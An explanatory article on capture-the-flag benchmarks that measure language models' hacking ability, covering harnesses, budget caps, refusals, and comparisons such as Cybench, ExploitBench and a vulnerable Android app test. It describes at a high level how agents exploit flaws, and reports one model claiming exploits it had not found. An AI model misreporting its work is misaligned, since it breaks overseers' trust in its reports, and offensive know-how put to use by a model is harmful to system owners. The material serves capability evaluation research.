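# Measuring how well language models can hack: capture-the-flag tests with a fixed budget

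## What is a capture-the-flag test of a language model?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise. Someone builds a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Whoever finds and submits the flag solves the challenge. People have trained and competed on these exercises since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have given them to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how well the models can hack. Companies charge for the text a model reads and writes, so testers limit what each attempt may use. A model's score therefore depends partly on that limit.

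### From contest to test

Capture-the-flag contests grew out of DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in the United States. *The DEFCON CTF VM* (fuzyll, 2016), an archive of old contest material, dates the first contest to 1996 and the current format to 2002. The early years had no clear rules. According to CTF Wiki, each team had to prepare its own target and defend it while attacking everyone else's. Attack-defense contests like these still exist, but testers of language models mostly use the "jeopardy" format, in which organizers post a board of separate challenges worth different numbers of points. Order of the Overflow, a team that has run the DEF CON contest, credits DEF CON with introducing that board. The format suits testing models because a challenge needs no opponent, so a tester can reuse it later with a different model.

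Other computer systems competed in capture-the-flag before language models did. In August 2016 DARPA, the US defense research agency, held what its *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes as the first all-computer tournament. Seven purpose-built systems played 96 rounds for nearly $4 million in prizes. They relied on specialized program-analysis techniques, whereas a language model is a general-purpose system that types the same commands a human contestant would.

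Most jeopardy challenges fall into a few categories. The examples below come from *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), a set of 200 challenges from New York University's annual contest.

| Category | What the solver must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Exploit a flaw in a website, such as a form that passes commands to the server | Get past a web server that answers ordinary web requests |
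| Cryptography | Recover a message without having the key | Find a secret code that is the sum of three others, given only encrypted versions |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a program does without its source code | Extract a flag from a program that fails to print it |
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Make a running program misbehave, often by corrupting its memory | Send a program more text than it has reserved space for |
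| Forensics | Recover hidden data from files, memory or network recordings | Turn a file of seemingly random numbers back into a QR code |

The set also has a miscellaneous category for whatever is left, such as a suspicious Android app.

Shao and colleagues give two reasons for using these challenges on language models. One is that the flag makes grading automatic: software compares the returned string with the stored one, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. The other is that a challenge calls for procedural knowledge. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about memory corruption by recalling a textbook. To solve a binary exploitation challenge it has to run the program, look at how it crashes, write an attack and fix the attack when it fails. (Recall can still get in through the back door, if the challenge and its solution were in the model's training data.)

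### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers put it in a loop to let it hack. They send it a prompt, run whatever command it writes in reply, add the output to the conversation and send the whole conversation back. A model in this loop is called an agent, and the software around it is called the harness. The harness includes the tools, the prompt, the memory handling and the stopping rules. A run is one attempt by one model at one challenge.

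For example, in a very easy invented cryptography challenge called "Tea Time", the harness starts a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer where the agent's commands can do no damage, and puts a file called note.txt in it. The prompt states that this is a capture-the-flag exercise, that flags look like flag{...}, and that the file is in the current folder. It also describes three tools, which run shell commands (bash), run Python programs and submit a flag. Published tests use much the same setup. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave its agents exactly these three tools and three tries at the flag.

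On the first turn, the model sends a command to print the file. The harness runs it, and the output is one line: `c3ludHtncm5fbmdfc2JoZX0=`. The equals sign at the end is typical of Base64, a common way of writing data in plain characters, so on the second turn the model sends a command to decode the line. The output is `synt{grn_ng_sbhe}`. This has the shape of a flag, and an agent might submit it and lose one of its three tries. But moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet turns "synt" into "flag", so on the third turn the model writes a line of Python to do that to the whole string. The output is `flag{tea_at_four}`, which the model submits on the fourth turn. It matches the flag, so the harness records a success and stops.

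Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. With invented but plausible counts, the run looks like this:

| Turn | Action | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print the file | 900 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | Decode the Base64 | 100 | 900 | 80 |
| 3 | Shift the letters | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | Submit the flag | 120 | 1,100 | 30 |
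| Total | | 1,220 | 3,000 | 270 |

The run uses 4,490 tokens, although the finished transcript is only 1,250 tokens long, because the model keeps nothing between turns and the harness has to send the entire history each time. Providers store input they have already processed and charge less for these cached tokens when they are sent again. Some testers make a similar allowance when they count tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests agents on a different kind of long task, counts each cached token as a tenth of a fresh input token and each output token as two. By that rule, the Tea Time run uses 2,060 tokens.

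Because the model rereads the conversation at every turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens used if each turn adds about the same amount of text. Agents in *ReproBench* (2026), which had to reproduce software vulnerabilities from scratch, averaged 48 messages and 3.2 million tokens a run, most of them cached, at an average cost of $0.89. Token use also varies widely between models. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), most agents took between 40 and 60 actions per run, but average use ranged from 8.8 million tokens for one model to 58.1 million for another, and models that used more tokens did not reliably do better. Harnesses can limit the growth by compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter. Kassianik and colleagues triggered it when the conversation reached 90% of the length the model can read at once.

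### What stops a run

Tea Time ended with a correct flag. The main result in most of these tests is the success rate, the share of runs that end with a correct flag within the limit.

The cap is the limit on what a model can use in a run. Inspect, a widely used harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, lets testers cap time, messages, tokens or cost. Testers choose very different caps. *Capture the Flags* (2026) allowed 200,000 tokens a run, while the institute has allowed up to 50 million in some of its own tests. Kassianik and colleagues capped most of their runs at $2.10 and did not tell the agents that they had a budget. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* could check how much of their budget was left, which gave them the chance to hurry up or change their approach.

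If the cap for Tea Time were 4,000 tokens, the harness would stop the run on the fourth turn, after the model had decoded the flag but before its submission was accepted, and the run would count as a failure. Under the weighted count, the same run would finish with almost half its allowance unused.

A run can also end when the agent has used up its tries on wrong answers. Some harnesses also provide a tool that lets the agent give up, to save money on hopeless attempts.

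The last way a run can end is in a refusal, where the model declines the task or the provider's filter blocks it. In Tea Time this would probably happen on the first turn, after fewer than a thousand tokens. A filter's refusal is usually easy to detect because the provider returns a code instead of an answer. A refusal written by the model is harder to detect. Kassianik and colleagues looked for replies that used no tool and contained an apology or a reference to policy, and stopped the run at the first one. They describe this method as a heuristic. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested eight models on 40 professional-level challenges in *Cybench* in 2024, they saw only five refusals, all from Claude 3 Opus. In the 2026 test by Kassianik and colleagues, which used nearly the same challenges, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs before issuing a command.

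### Who runs the tests, and why

AI developers test their own models to decide whether any has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its capabilities are. A generous budget makes sense for these tests because the worst mistake is to underestimate the model, and a real attacker may be willing to spend more than the tester did.

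Government institutes mostly want to see how models' abilities change over time. The UK institute has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute reports that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require ten or more years of experience. It tests models under the same cap of 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years are comparable, but those results may understate what the models could do with more tokens.

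Academic groups tend to want to rank models on public challenges that others can rerun. Their early results were soon out of date. The best model in the 2024 Cybench test solved 17.5% of the challenges, and newer models solve far more.

These tests also matter to security firms and in-house security teams that might buy an agent. Kassianik and colleagues write with these buyers in mind and ask how much capability a dollar buys. This changes what counts as a failure. Six runs of one model, MiniMax M3, broke down because of errors on the provider's side, and the researchers counted them as failures because they were measuring the whole system as deployed. A developer who wanted to know what the model can do would have good reason to exclude those runs.

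### Five reasons for a failed run

A failed run scores zero whatever the cause. The model may have lacked the skill, run out of budget, refused the task, or been unlucky, or the harness or the challenge may have been broken. These tests are hard to interpret mostly because the success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The logs record how a run ended but not why it failed. Shao and colleagues sorted GPT-4's failures: it gave up in 38% of them, hit the limit on rounds in 25%, submitted a wrong answer in another 25%, failed to connect to the challenge in 7% and ran out of room for text in 5%. A run that hits a limit did not necessarily fail for lack of budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes, reports on two unnamed open models, E and F. Model E reached the cap of 2.5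 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the cap produced almost no additional solves. In the transcripts, Model E often got stuck and kept restating the same plan after it had failed, so the problem was mostly a lack of skill rather than budget.

When the UK institute and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets on private tasks, success rates rose substantially, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The only reliable way to tell whether a cap is limiting a model's score is to raise it and run the test again.

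Broken challenges are surprisingly common. On InterCode, a set of 79 fairly easy challenges, Seah and colleagues searched the failed runs for signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or services that timed out. They found such signs in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. One challenge depended on a file from the internet that the sandbox could not reach, and both models failed it ten times out of ten. In another, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The percentages are rough because they come from a keyword search, and an error message in a transcript does not prove that the error caused the failure. Seah and colleagues also point out that the affected challenges could still be solved by other routes, which a more capable model would probably have found. If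 so, broken challenges lower weaker models' scores more and exaggerate the gap between them and stronger models.

Luck also affects the result, because a model's replies are partly random. Two runs with identical settings can differ from the first command. Seah and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every InterCode challenge. Of the 79 challenges, Model E solved 39 in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same with 45. For about half of the challenges, a single attempt could therefore have produced either result.

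## What have comparisons with a fixed dollar budget found?

Two comparisons from the summer of 2026 limited how much money models could spend on each run. One gave fifteen models up to $10 a run to break into a single app built for the test. The other gave most of its models $2.10 a run on 39 challenges from Cybench, the set of professional-level contest problems that Zhang and colleagues assembled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first in both. A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek also did well in each comparison, but it was a different model each time, and each did badly in the other comparison.

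### One app, fifteen models

Kasra Rahjerdi, a security researcher who posts online as jc4p, published the first comparison in June 2026 as *I built a vulnerable app and spent $1,500 seeing if LLMs could hack it*. He built a fake book-review app for Android and hid the flag in one user's private reviews. Each model received the app's installation file and a description of the challenge.

The app normally fetched its data through an API, a program on a server that answers requests from the app. Rahjerdi describes this API as very secure. But the reviews were stored in Firebase, a database service from Google, and the installation file contained the details needed to connect to it. A solver could unpack the file, use those details to sign up with Firebase directly, and read the whole database without going through the API. Security people call this broken access control. Rahjerdi has found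 real apps that also had a well-defended API but left the database wide open.

He wrote on the discussion site Hacker News, as jc4p, that he had found the original flaw in about 15 minutes with some help from Claude. He spent around 20 hours building the test and valued that time at about $5,000, more than three times what the models cost.

He planned ten runs for each model and stopped when the bill reached $1,500. Every run had a cap of $10 and two hours. Nine models got all ten runs, and he listed six others separately "for completion's sake". The table below puts the nine first. His token counts exclude cached tokens.

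| Model | Solved | Average cost per run | Cost per solve | Median tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7/10 | $6.62 | $9.46 | 260,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3/10 | $0.19 | $0.62 | 194,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2/10 | $9.15 | $45.75 | 390,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2/10 | $3.23 | $16.15 | 113,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0/10 | $0.08 | none | 191,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0/10 | $1.04 | none | 9,000 |
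| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0/10 | $2.17 | none | 108,000 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0/10 | $0.72 | none | 281,000 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 0/10 | $0.53 | none | 413,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1/4 | $8.68 | $34.73 | 1,250,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1/1 | $1.02 | $1.02 | 226,000 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0/6 | $8.71 | none | 7,320,000 |
| Grok Build 0.1 | 0/6 | $1.53 | none | 332,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0/3 | $6.75 | none | 1,160,000 |
| Owl Alpha | 0/10 | $0.00 | none | 271,000 |

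Cost per solve is the total spent on a model's runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It is easy to confuse with cost per run. Notebookcheck's press account of the test, *GPT-5.5 dominates $1,500 LLM hacking test while Gemini refuses to even try*, opens by saying that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the challenge for $0.62 per attempt, but an attempt cost $0.19.

Success depended mostly on whether a model attacked the database. In almost every run, GPT-5.5 turned to Firebase as soon as it had unpacked the app. DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried Firebase in five of its ten runs. In the other five it realized that it could get in, but in two of those it then tried to use its Firebase login on the API, so it solved the challenge only three times. MiniMax M2.7 made the same mistake in all ten runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash noticed Firebase early, much as V4 Pro had in its successful runs,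 but ended by reporting that the API seemed secure. Step 3.7 Flash mapped the API carefully but claimed exploits it hadn't found. Rahjerdi ran that model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers, and he suspects that the service may have supplied a compressed version.

The $10 cap constrained some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent an average of $9.15 per run, and the cap ended five of its runs when it was already on the right path. If all five had succeeded with a little more money, Sonnet would have matched GPT-5.5's score of seven out of ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19 cents, about 2% of its allowance, so raising the cap to $20 would have made no difference to it.

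Most of that difference in spending comes from price. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used similar numbers of uncached tokens, 260,000 and 194,000 at the median, but a GPT-5.5 run cost about 35 times as much. Qwen 3.7 Max's median run used 28 times as many uncached tokens as GPT-5.5's but cost only about a third more. A ranking by tokens would therefore look quite different from a ranking by dollars. Qwen's count may be high because its provider cached very little, in which case the conversation history would have counted in full each time the harness resent it.

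Refusals determined several of the other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview generally refused at once, which is why its median run used only 9,000 tokens. Its average cost of $1.04 is high for so little text, so a few runs probably went on much longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash also tended to refuse early, though in two runs it worked on the problem first. Claude Opus 4.8 refused later. Rahjerdi writes that it got very close to the answer several times before its guardrails ended the session, so its score of two out of ten is at best a lower bound on its skill.

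GPT-5.5 had an advantage because OpenAI had already approved Rahjerdi's account for security research, which he gives as the reason the model never refused. Testing it from an ordinary account would have shown how much the approval helped, but he said in Hacker News replies that cost and usage quotas kept him from opening a new one. He also noted that Claude's guardrails end the session, while OpenAI's slow down the whole account. That slowdown could also affect later runs.

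The harness also differed between models. Claude ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the other models ran in a harness called pi, with an extension meant to force them to keep trying. All the models ran at a high reasoning setting and, where the provider allowed it, at the same temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Rahjerdi says that his test is "not a scientific eval" and that he did it for fun.

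Multiplying each average cost by the number of runs gives a total of about $355 for the table, compared with the $1,500 in the title. The other $1,145 or so, roughly three quarters of the money, is unexplained, though some of it may have gone on the runs he made on his own machine before the full test. The solve rates and costs describe only the listed runs. If the rest of the money paid for more attempts by the same models, including those attempts could improve or worsen some models' results.

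### Thirty-nine challenges, one harness

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer removed many of these differences in their July 2026 study. They ran each model three times on 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges, for 117 runs per model. All the models worked in Inspect with the same three tools as in the Tea Time example. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, used up its three tries, refused, or reached the $2.10 cap. The full set of runs could therefore cost at most about $246 per model.

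| Model | Cap per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after account verification | $2.10 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | $2.10 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after account verification | $2.10 | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before account verification | $2.10 | 79.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.10 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June run) | $2.10 | 74.4% |
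| GLM 5.2 | $2.10 | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after account verification | $2.10 | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $2.10 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before account verification | $2.10 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | $2.10 | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | $2.10 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $0.80 | 29.1% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | $2.10 | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before account verification | $2.10 | 9.4% |
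| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% |

The three GPT-5.6 models appear twice because the researchers tested them again about two weeks later, after OpenAI had admitted their account to the first tier of its Trusted Verification program. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near the bottom of the table to second place. In its first test, it had refused 106 of the 117 runs and solved all 11 that it attempted. Terra also improved, by about 20 percentage points.

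Luna, the third model in the family, scored about seven points lower. Verification should not make a model less able to solve challenges, so something else must have changed between the two tests, even if it was only luck. Kassianik and colleagues point out that the date and OpenAI's systems may have differed as well as the account's status, and they don't claim that verification caused the whole change. Still, verification seems the most likely explanation for Sol's jump of almost 78 points.

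DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is hard to compare with the others because its cap was $0.75, just over a third of what most models had. For a fairer comparison, the researchers rescored finished runs, counting each as a failure if the model had spent more than $0.80 before finding the flag. On that basis DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1%, still far ahead of V4 Pro's 43.9%. But V4 Pro is also more expensive to run. In Rahjerdi's test the two models used almost the same number of uncached tokens per run, and V4 Pro cost more than twice as much. If the same price ratio holds on Cybench, $0.75 buys about as much work from V4 Pro as $0.32 does from V4 Flash. V4 Pro may be the weaker model on these challenges, or the cap may have stopped it too soon.

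V4 Pro may also have faced a slightly different set of challenges. Its score of 43.9% doesn't match any whole number of solves out of 117, but it does match 50 out of 114, which would fit 38 challenges run three times each. Even with a common harness, then, the tests may not be identical, though one missing challenge could not account for a gap of this size.

The top models in the table have little room to improve their scores. GPT-5.5 failed only 7 of its 117 runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, reports in *the ai security landscape* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Once a model can solve every task, the test can't measure how much better the next model is, though it can still compare how much each model costs to reach that score. Because the challenges are public, models may also have seen solutions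 in training, and Kassianik and colleagues warn against reading their scores as a clean leaderboard.

The ranking also depended on the kind of work, so the Cybench scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for investigating break-ins. In a defensive exercise from the same study, models answered 31 questions about two simulated attacks by searching records in Splunk, a product companies use to store and search computer logs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. Claude Fable 5, which had refused every offensive challenge, earned 88.4%. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point.

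### Comparing the two

Seven models appear in both tests, and GPT-5.5 leads in each. This is the best-supported result because the two tests used different targets, harnesses and caps. A newer OpenAI model does not necessarily achieve more per dollar. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Sol's average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

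Below first place, the results of the two tests agree much less. Qwen 3.7 Max solved none of its six runs on the book-review app but 71.8% of its Cybench runs. MiniMax M3 solved none of three and 76.5%, and Step 3.7 Flash none of ten and 40.2%. Part of the reason is that Rahjerdi's test had only one target, which required one particular idea. MiniMax M2.7 made the same wrong move in all ten of its runs, so the last nine added little information. Cybench's 39 challenges require many different ideas, so a model that misses one can still solve other challenges.

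The app also cost more to solve than most Cybench tasks. GPT-5.5 found 107 of its 110 Cybench flags within $0.80 per run, but spent an average of $6.62 per run on the app.

DeepSeek V4 Flash shows the opposite pattern. It gave up on the app after spending an average of 8 cents, but 12 of its 101 Cybench solves came only after it had spent more than 80 cents, and some took over 800 commands. The harness, the instructions or the task could explain why it was far more persistent on Cybench, since all three differed between the two studies.

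The UK AI Security Institute found V4 Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the leading models by six to ten months. So V4 Pro is probably a capable model somewhat behind the leaders, and its 43.9% on Cybench likely understates its ability. Its one-solve lead over the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on the app is probably due more to Opus's guardrails than to V4 Pro's skill. The institute adds that its finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

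Both tests support the idea that an inexpensive model can be worth considering, as does later work. In *Watching Agents Work*, the security company ProjectDiscovery ran models against 54 targets and found that the most expensive approach cost roughly a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Open and closed models appeared throughout the price range. The strongest performer, Kimi K3, cost $24.09 for the whole set, or about 45 cents a target. All the closed models came from Anthropic, so the study cannot show how OpenAI's or Google's would have compared.

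*CWE-bench* (2026), which tests defensive work, found a similar spread among models released since the summer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, 67.1%, at $1.85 a run. That was 9.5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reached 57.6% at 4 cents a run, but Opus 5.5 cost nearly 50 times as much. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder all cost more than Opus 5.5 and scored lower.

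In the two summer tests, Rahjerdi's approved account and the two sets of GPT-5.6 results also suggest that a company's access rules can matter more than its model's ability. A model's name and score alone don't show which kind of account was used. Neither test can show what Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done without refusals, because a model that stops at the first prompt produces almost nothing to judge.

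These comparisons also don't settle whether models should get equal dollar budgets. A $10 cap cut Sonnet off in the middle of promising work and left V4 Pro with more than $9 unspent. With ten runs on one app, or three on each of 39 challenges, some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. V4 Pro had the most striking price in either test, but neither result shows what it can do with a few dollars, because it stopped at 19 cents on the app and had a limit of 75 cents on Cybench.

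## How are the challenges built, ranked by difficulty and scored?

Qwen 3.7 Max's very different results on Cybench and the book-review app show how much a score depends on the target. Test builders must decide where the targets come from, what surrounds them, how much to tell the model, how many answers to accept and what counts as success. These decisions also affect how well anyone can predict which challenges will be hard.

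### Where the targets come from

Reusing challenges from old contests takes the least work, because they already exist, have known solutions, and come with records of how human teams did. But the solutions are often public, so a model may recall one instead of working it out. A target built for the test, like Rahjerdi's app, has no published solution at first, but it takes time to build, and its flaw is one the builder happened to think of.

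Other testers use real software with a known bug. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) covers 40 bugs in 25 systems, for which the finders received rewards of $10 to $30,485. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes CyberGym, a larger set from the same year with 1,507 tasks based on flaws that a Google testing service found in real programs. Nobody planted these flaws, so they are closer to what an attacker would meet, but most have a public description and a fix.

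The most realistic challenges use current software with no planted bug. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, has models attack phones, databases and other systems in everyday use. A success can mean that the model found a flaw nobody knew about. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have no flaw that would let anyone reach the goal.

A contest challenge needs only a small environment that is easy to copy. In Cybench, the agent works in a container (a packaged, isolated system) running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools, and attacks a server in a second container. For each challenge, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a script that solves it, which they rerun automatically to confirm that the challenge still works. A check like this would catch some of the faults that Seah and colleagues found in InterCode, though not a wrong file name in the prompt.

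Real software is harder to keep unchanged. *ExploitBench*, a test built on browser bugs, fixes every component to a particular date so that someone rebuilding a target years later would get the same one. Each target takes up about 80 gigabytes. Irregular keeps racks of physical devices and resets them between runs, because even a small change, such as installing a default app, can add or remove a way to break in.

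### Hints and submissions

CyberGym has four difficulty levels, from Level 3 (easiest) to Level 0 (hardest), so a score means little without the level. ExploitBench gives the model the code change that fixed the bug, which shows it where to look. FrontierCyber gives the model only a goal and a starting point.

Testers also differ in how many answers they accept. Zhang and colleagues allowed one submission, Kassianik and colleagues allowed three, and ExploitBench has no limit. A flag is too long to guess, so extra tries mostly help a model that submits a half-decoded string, as an agent might have done in Tea Time. Extra tries matter more when answers are short. For example, one of Cybench's intermediate questions asks what type of value gets past a login check, and the answer is "boolean". There are only a few types, so a model with unlimited tries could try every one. ExploitBench avoids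 this problem because its grader changes the secret values with every submission and reports only which steps the model has completed.

### Contest challenges: Cybench and NYU CTF Bench

Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's 40 challenges from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. They measured each challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

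This rating predicted the 2024 results well. Between them, the eight models solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none above that. Each model had one attempt of 15 turns, and most could read up to 6,000 tokens and write up to 2,000 per turn, for a maximum of 120,000 tokens. This small budget may have made the cutoff sharper, because a problem that takes a team of experts hours may not be solvable in 15 commands.

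Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score then, solving seven challenges (17.5%). In the 2026 test by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.0% of its runs, so it solved at least 32 of the 39 challenges on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 had a much larger budget and two more submissions, and the solutions had been public for longer. But GLM 4.7 Flash succeeded in only about a quarter of its runs under the same cap as GPT-5.5, so the better conditions can't explain most of the improvement.

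First solve time measures the fastest team rather than a typical one, and a strong team at one contest may be faster than the best team at another. Zhang and colleagues warn about this when they report that GPT-4o, with hints, solved a challenge that had taken people 52 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures its tasks by the time a human expert needs, so it can express progress as a time horizon, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, for an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

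NYU CTF Bench has five times as many challenges as Cybench, all from one university contest. Their difficulty ratings are the points that the organizers assigned before anyone had tried the challenges. Zhang and colleagues compared the two benchmarks' scales using "Cell", which has the highest difficulty rating in the NYU set. They judged it about as hard as a Cybench challenge with a first solve time of 45 minutes, far below Cybench's hardest. A challenge rated hard in one set can therefore be only moderately difficult by the standards of another. The larger number of challenges in NYU CTF Bench makes a score less dependent on luck, but a strong model will run out of difficult ones sooner than on Cybench.

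Because the early models failed most of Cybench, Zhang and colleagues added subtasks, a series of questions leading up to the flag. In a challenge involving a website protected by one-time passwords, the model must first identify the file that contains the login details, then answer three questions about the flaw, and finally give the flag. GPT-4o got only the second question wrong, so it scored four out of five on the subtasks. It would have received full marks if only the flag counted.

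A different model came first on each measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without help, 17.5%. GPT-4o found the most flags when guided by subtasks, also 17.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of subtasks, 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the challenges on its own, so it could do many of the steps but seldom put them together. Guidance didn't help every model. Sonnet solved one challenge fewer with it than without, though that difference could easily be luck.

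### ExploitBench: credit for each step

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives a model credit for how far it gets into a single, very difficult target. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with V8's normal defenses switched on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack on each bug.

The grader checks for 16 achievements, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five tiers. The lowest tier requires the model to make V8 run the faulty code, and the highest requires it to take control of the program. Each model had three runs per bug, with a cap of 300 turns and no limit on spending. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs.

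| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the engine | Got past the engine's sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
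| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results depend heavily on what counts as success. If a model had to run code of its choice to score, eight of the nine models would tie at zero. If triggering the bug were enough, as it is in CyberGym, GPT-5.5 would be second to Mythos, with 27 bugs to 37. Some models also switch order in the middle column, where Gemini is ahead of GPT-5.5.

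The first column barely measures skill, because the models had seen the fix and knew which code to reach. Some fixes also came with a test that triggers part of the problem, so the second column isn't entirely the model's own work either. The whole table is generous, since one successful run out of three is enough to count. On the typical bug where Mythos reached the final stage, it did so in two of its three runs. Mythos cost an average of $204 per run, nearly a hundred times the cap that Kassianik and colleagues used for most models.

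By September 2026, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench with its production safeguards off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%. OpenAI doesn't say whether these percentages count bugs on which a model ran its own code or include credit for earlier steps. The difference matters little for a perfect score, but it changes what Sol's score means. If 78.5% is the share of the 16 achievements, Sol could have reached it without completing one attack, because a model that earned every achievement except the two in the top tier would score 87.5%. Nor does 78.5% correspond to a whole number of bugs out of 41 (32 would be 78.0% and 33 would be 80.5%), so if OpenAI used all 41, it must have averaged several runs or given partial credit.

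### FrontierCyber: predicting difficulty without a known solution

Each of Irregular's challenges has three parts. The environment is a real system, such as a phone or a database. The objective might be to read a file or reach the phone's contacts, and a hidden flag or marker confirms that the model has done it. The configuration fixes the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. The model can reach the objective by any route.

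No human team has a recorded time for these challenges, and Irregular doesn't know the answers either. So it predicts the difficulty from features of the target, such as its programming language, its complexity, its defenses and how thoroughly others have searched it for flaws. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then compares the predictions with how models perform.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results that can serve as a test of the predictions:

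| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

If the ratings worked as intended, success rates would fall from Easy to Hard. Sol's rises slightly. Astra, the stronger model, did clearly better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. The ratings therefore identified a group that was easy for Astra, and perhaps a group that neither model could solve, but they didn't separate Medium from Hard.

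Some of this could be chance. Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges in each band, but if its percentages and totals count the same solves, they imply that Easy has about 15 to 60 challenges and Elite has at most about 30. Sol's 14% on Easy would then be only two to nine solves, too few to show whether those challenges were really as hard for it as the others. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, but they were tested on the same challenges, so a few badly rated ones could have produced the pattern in both.

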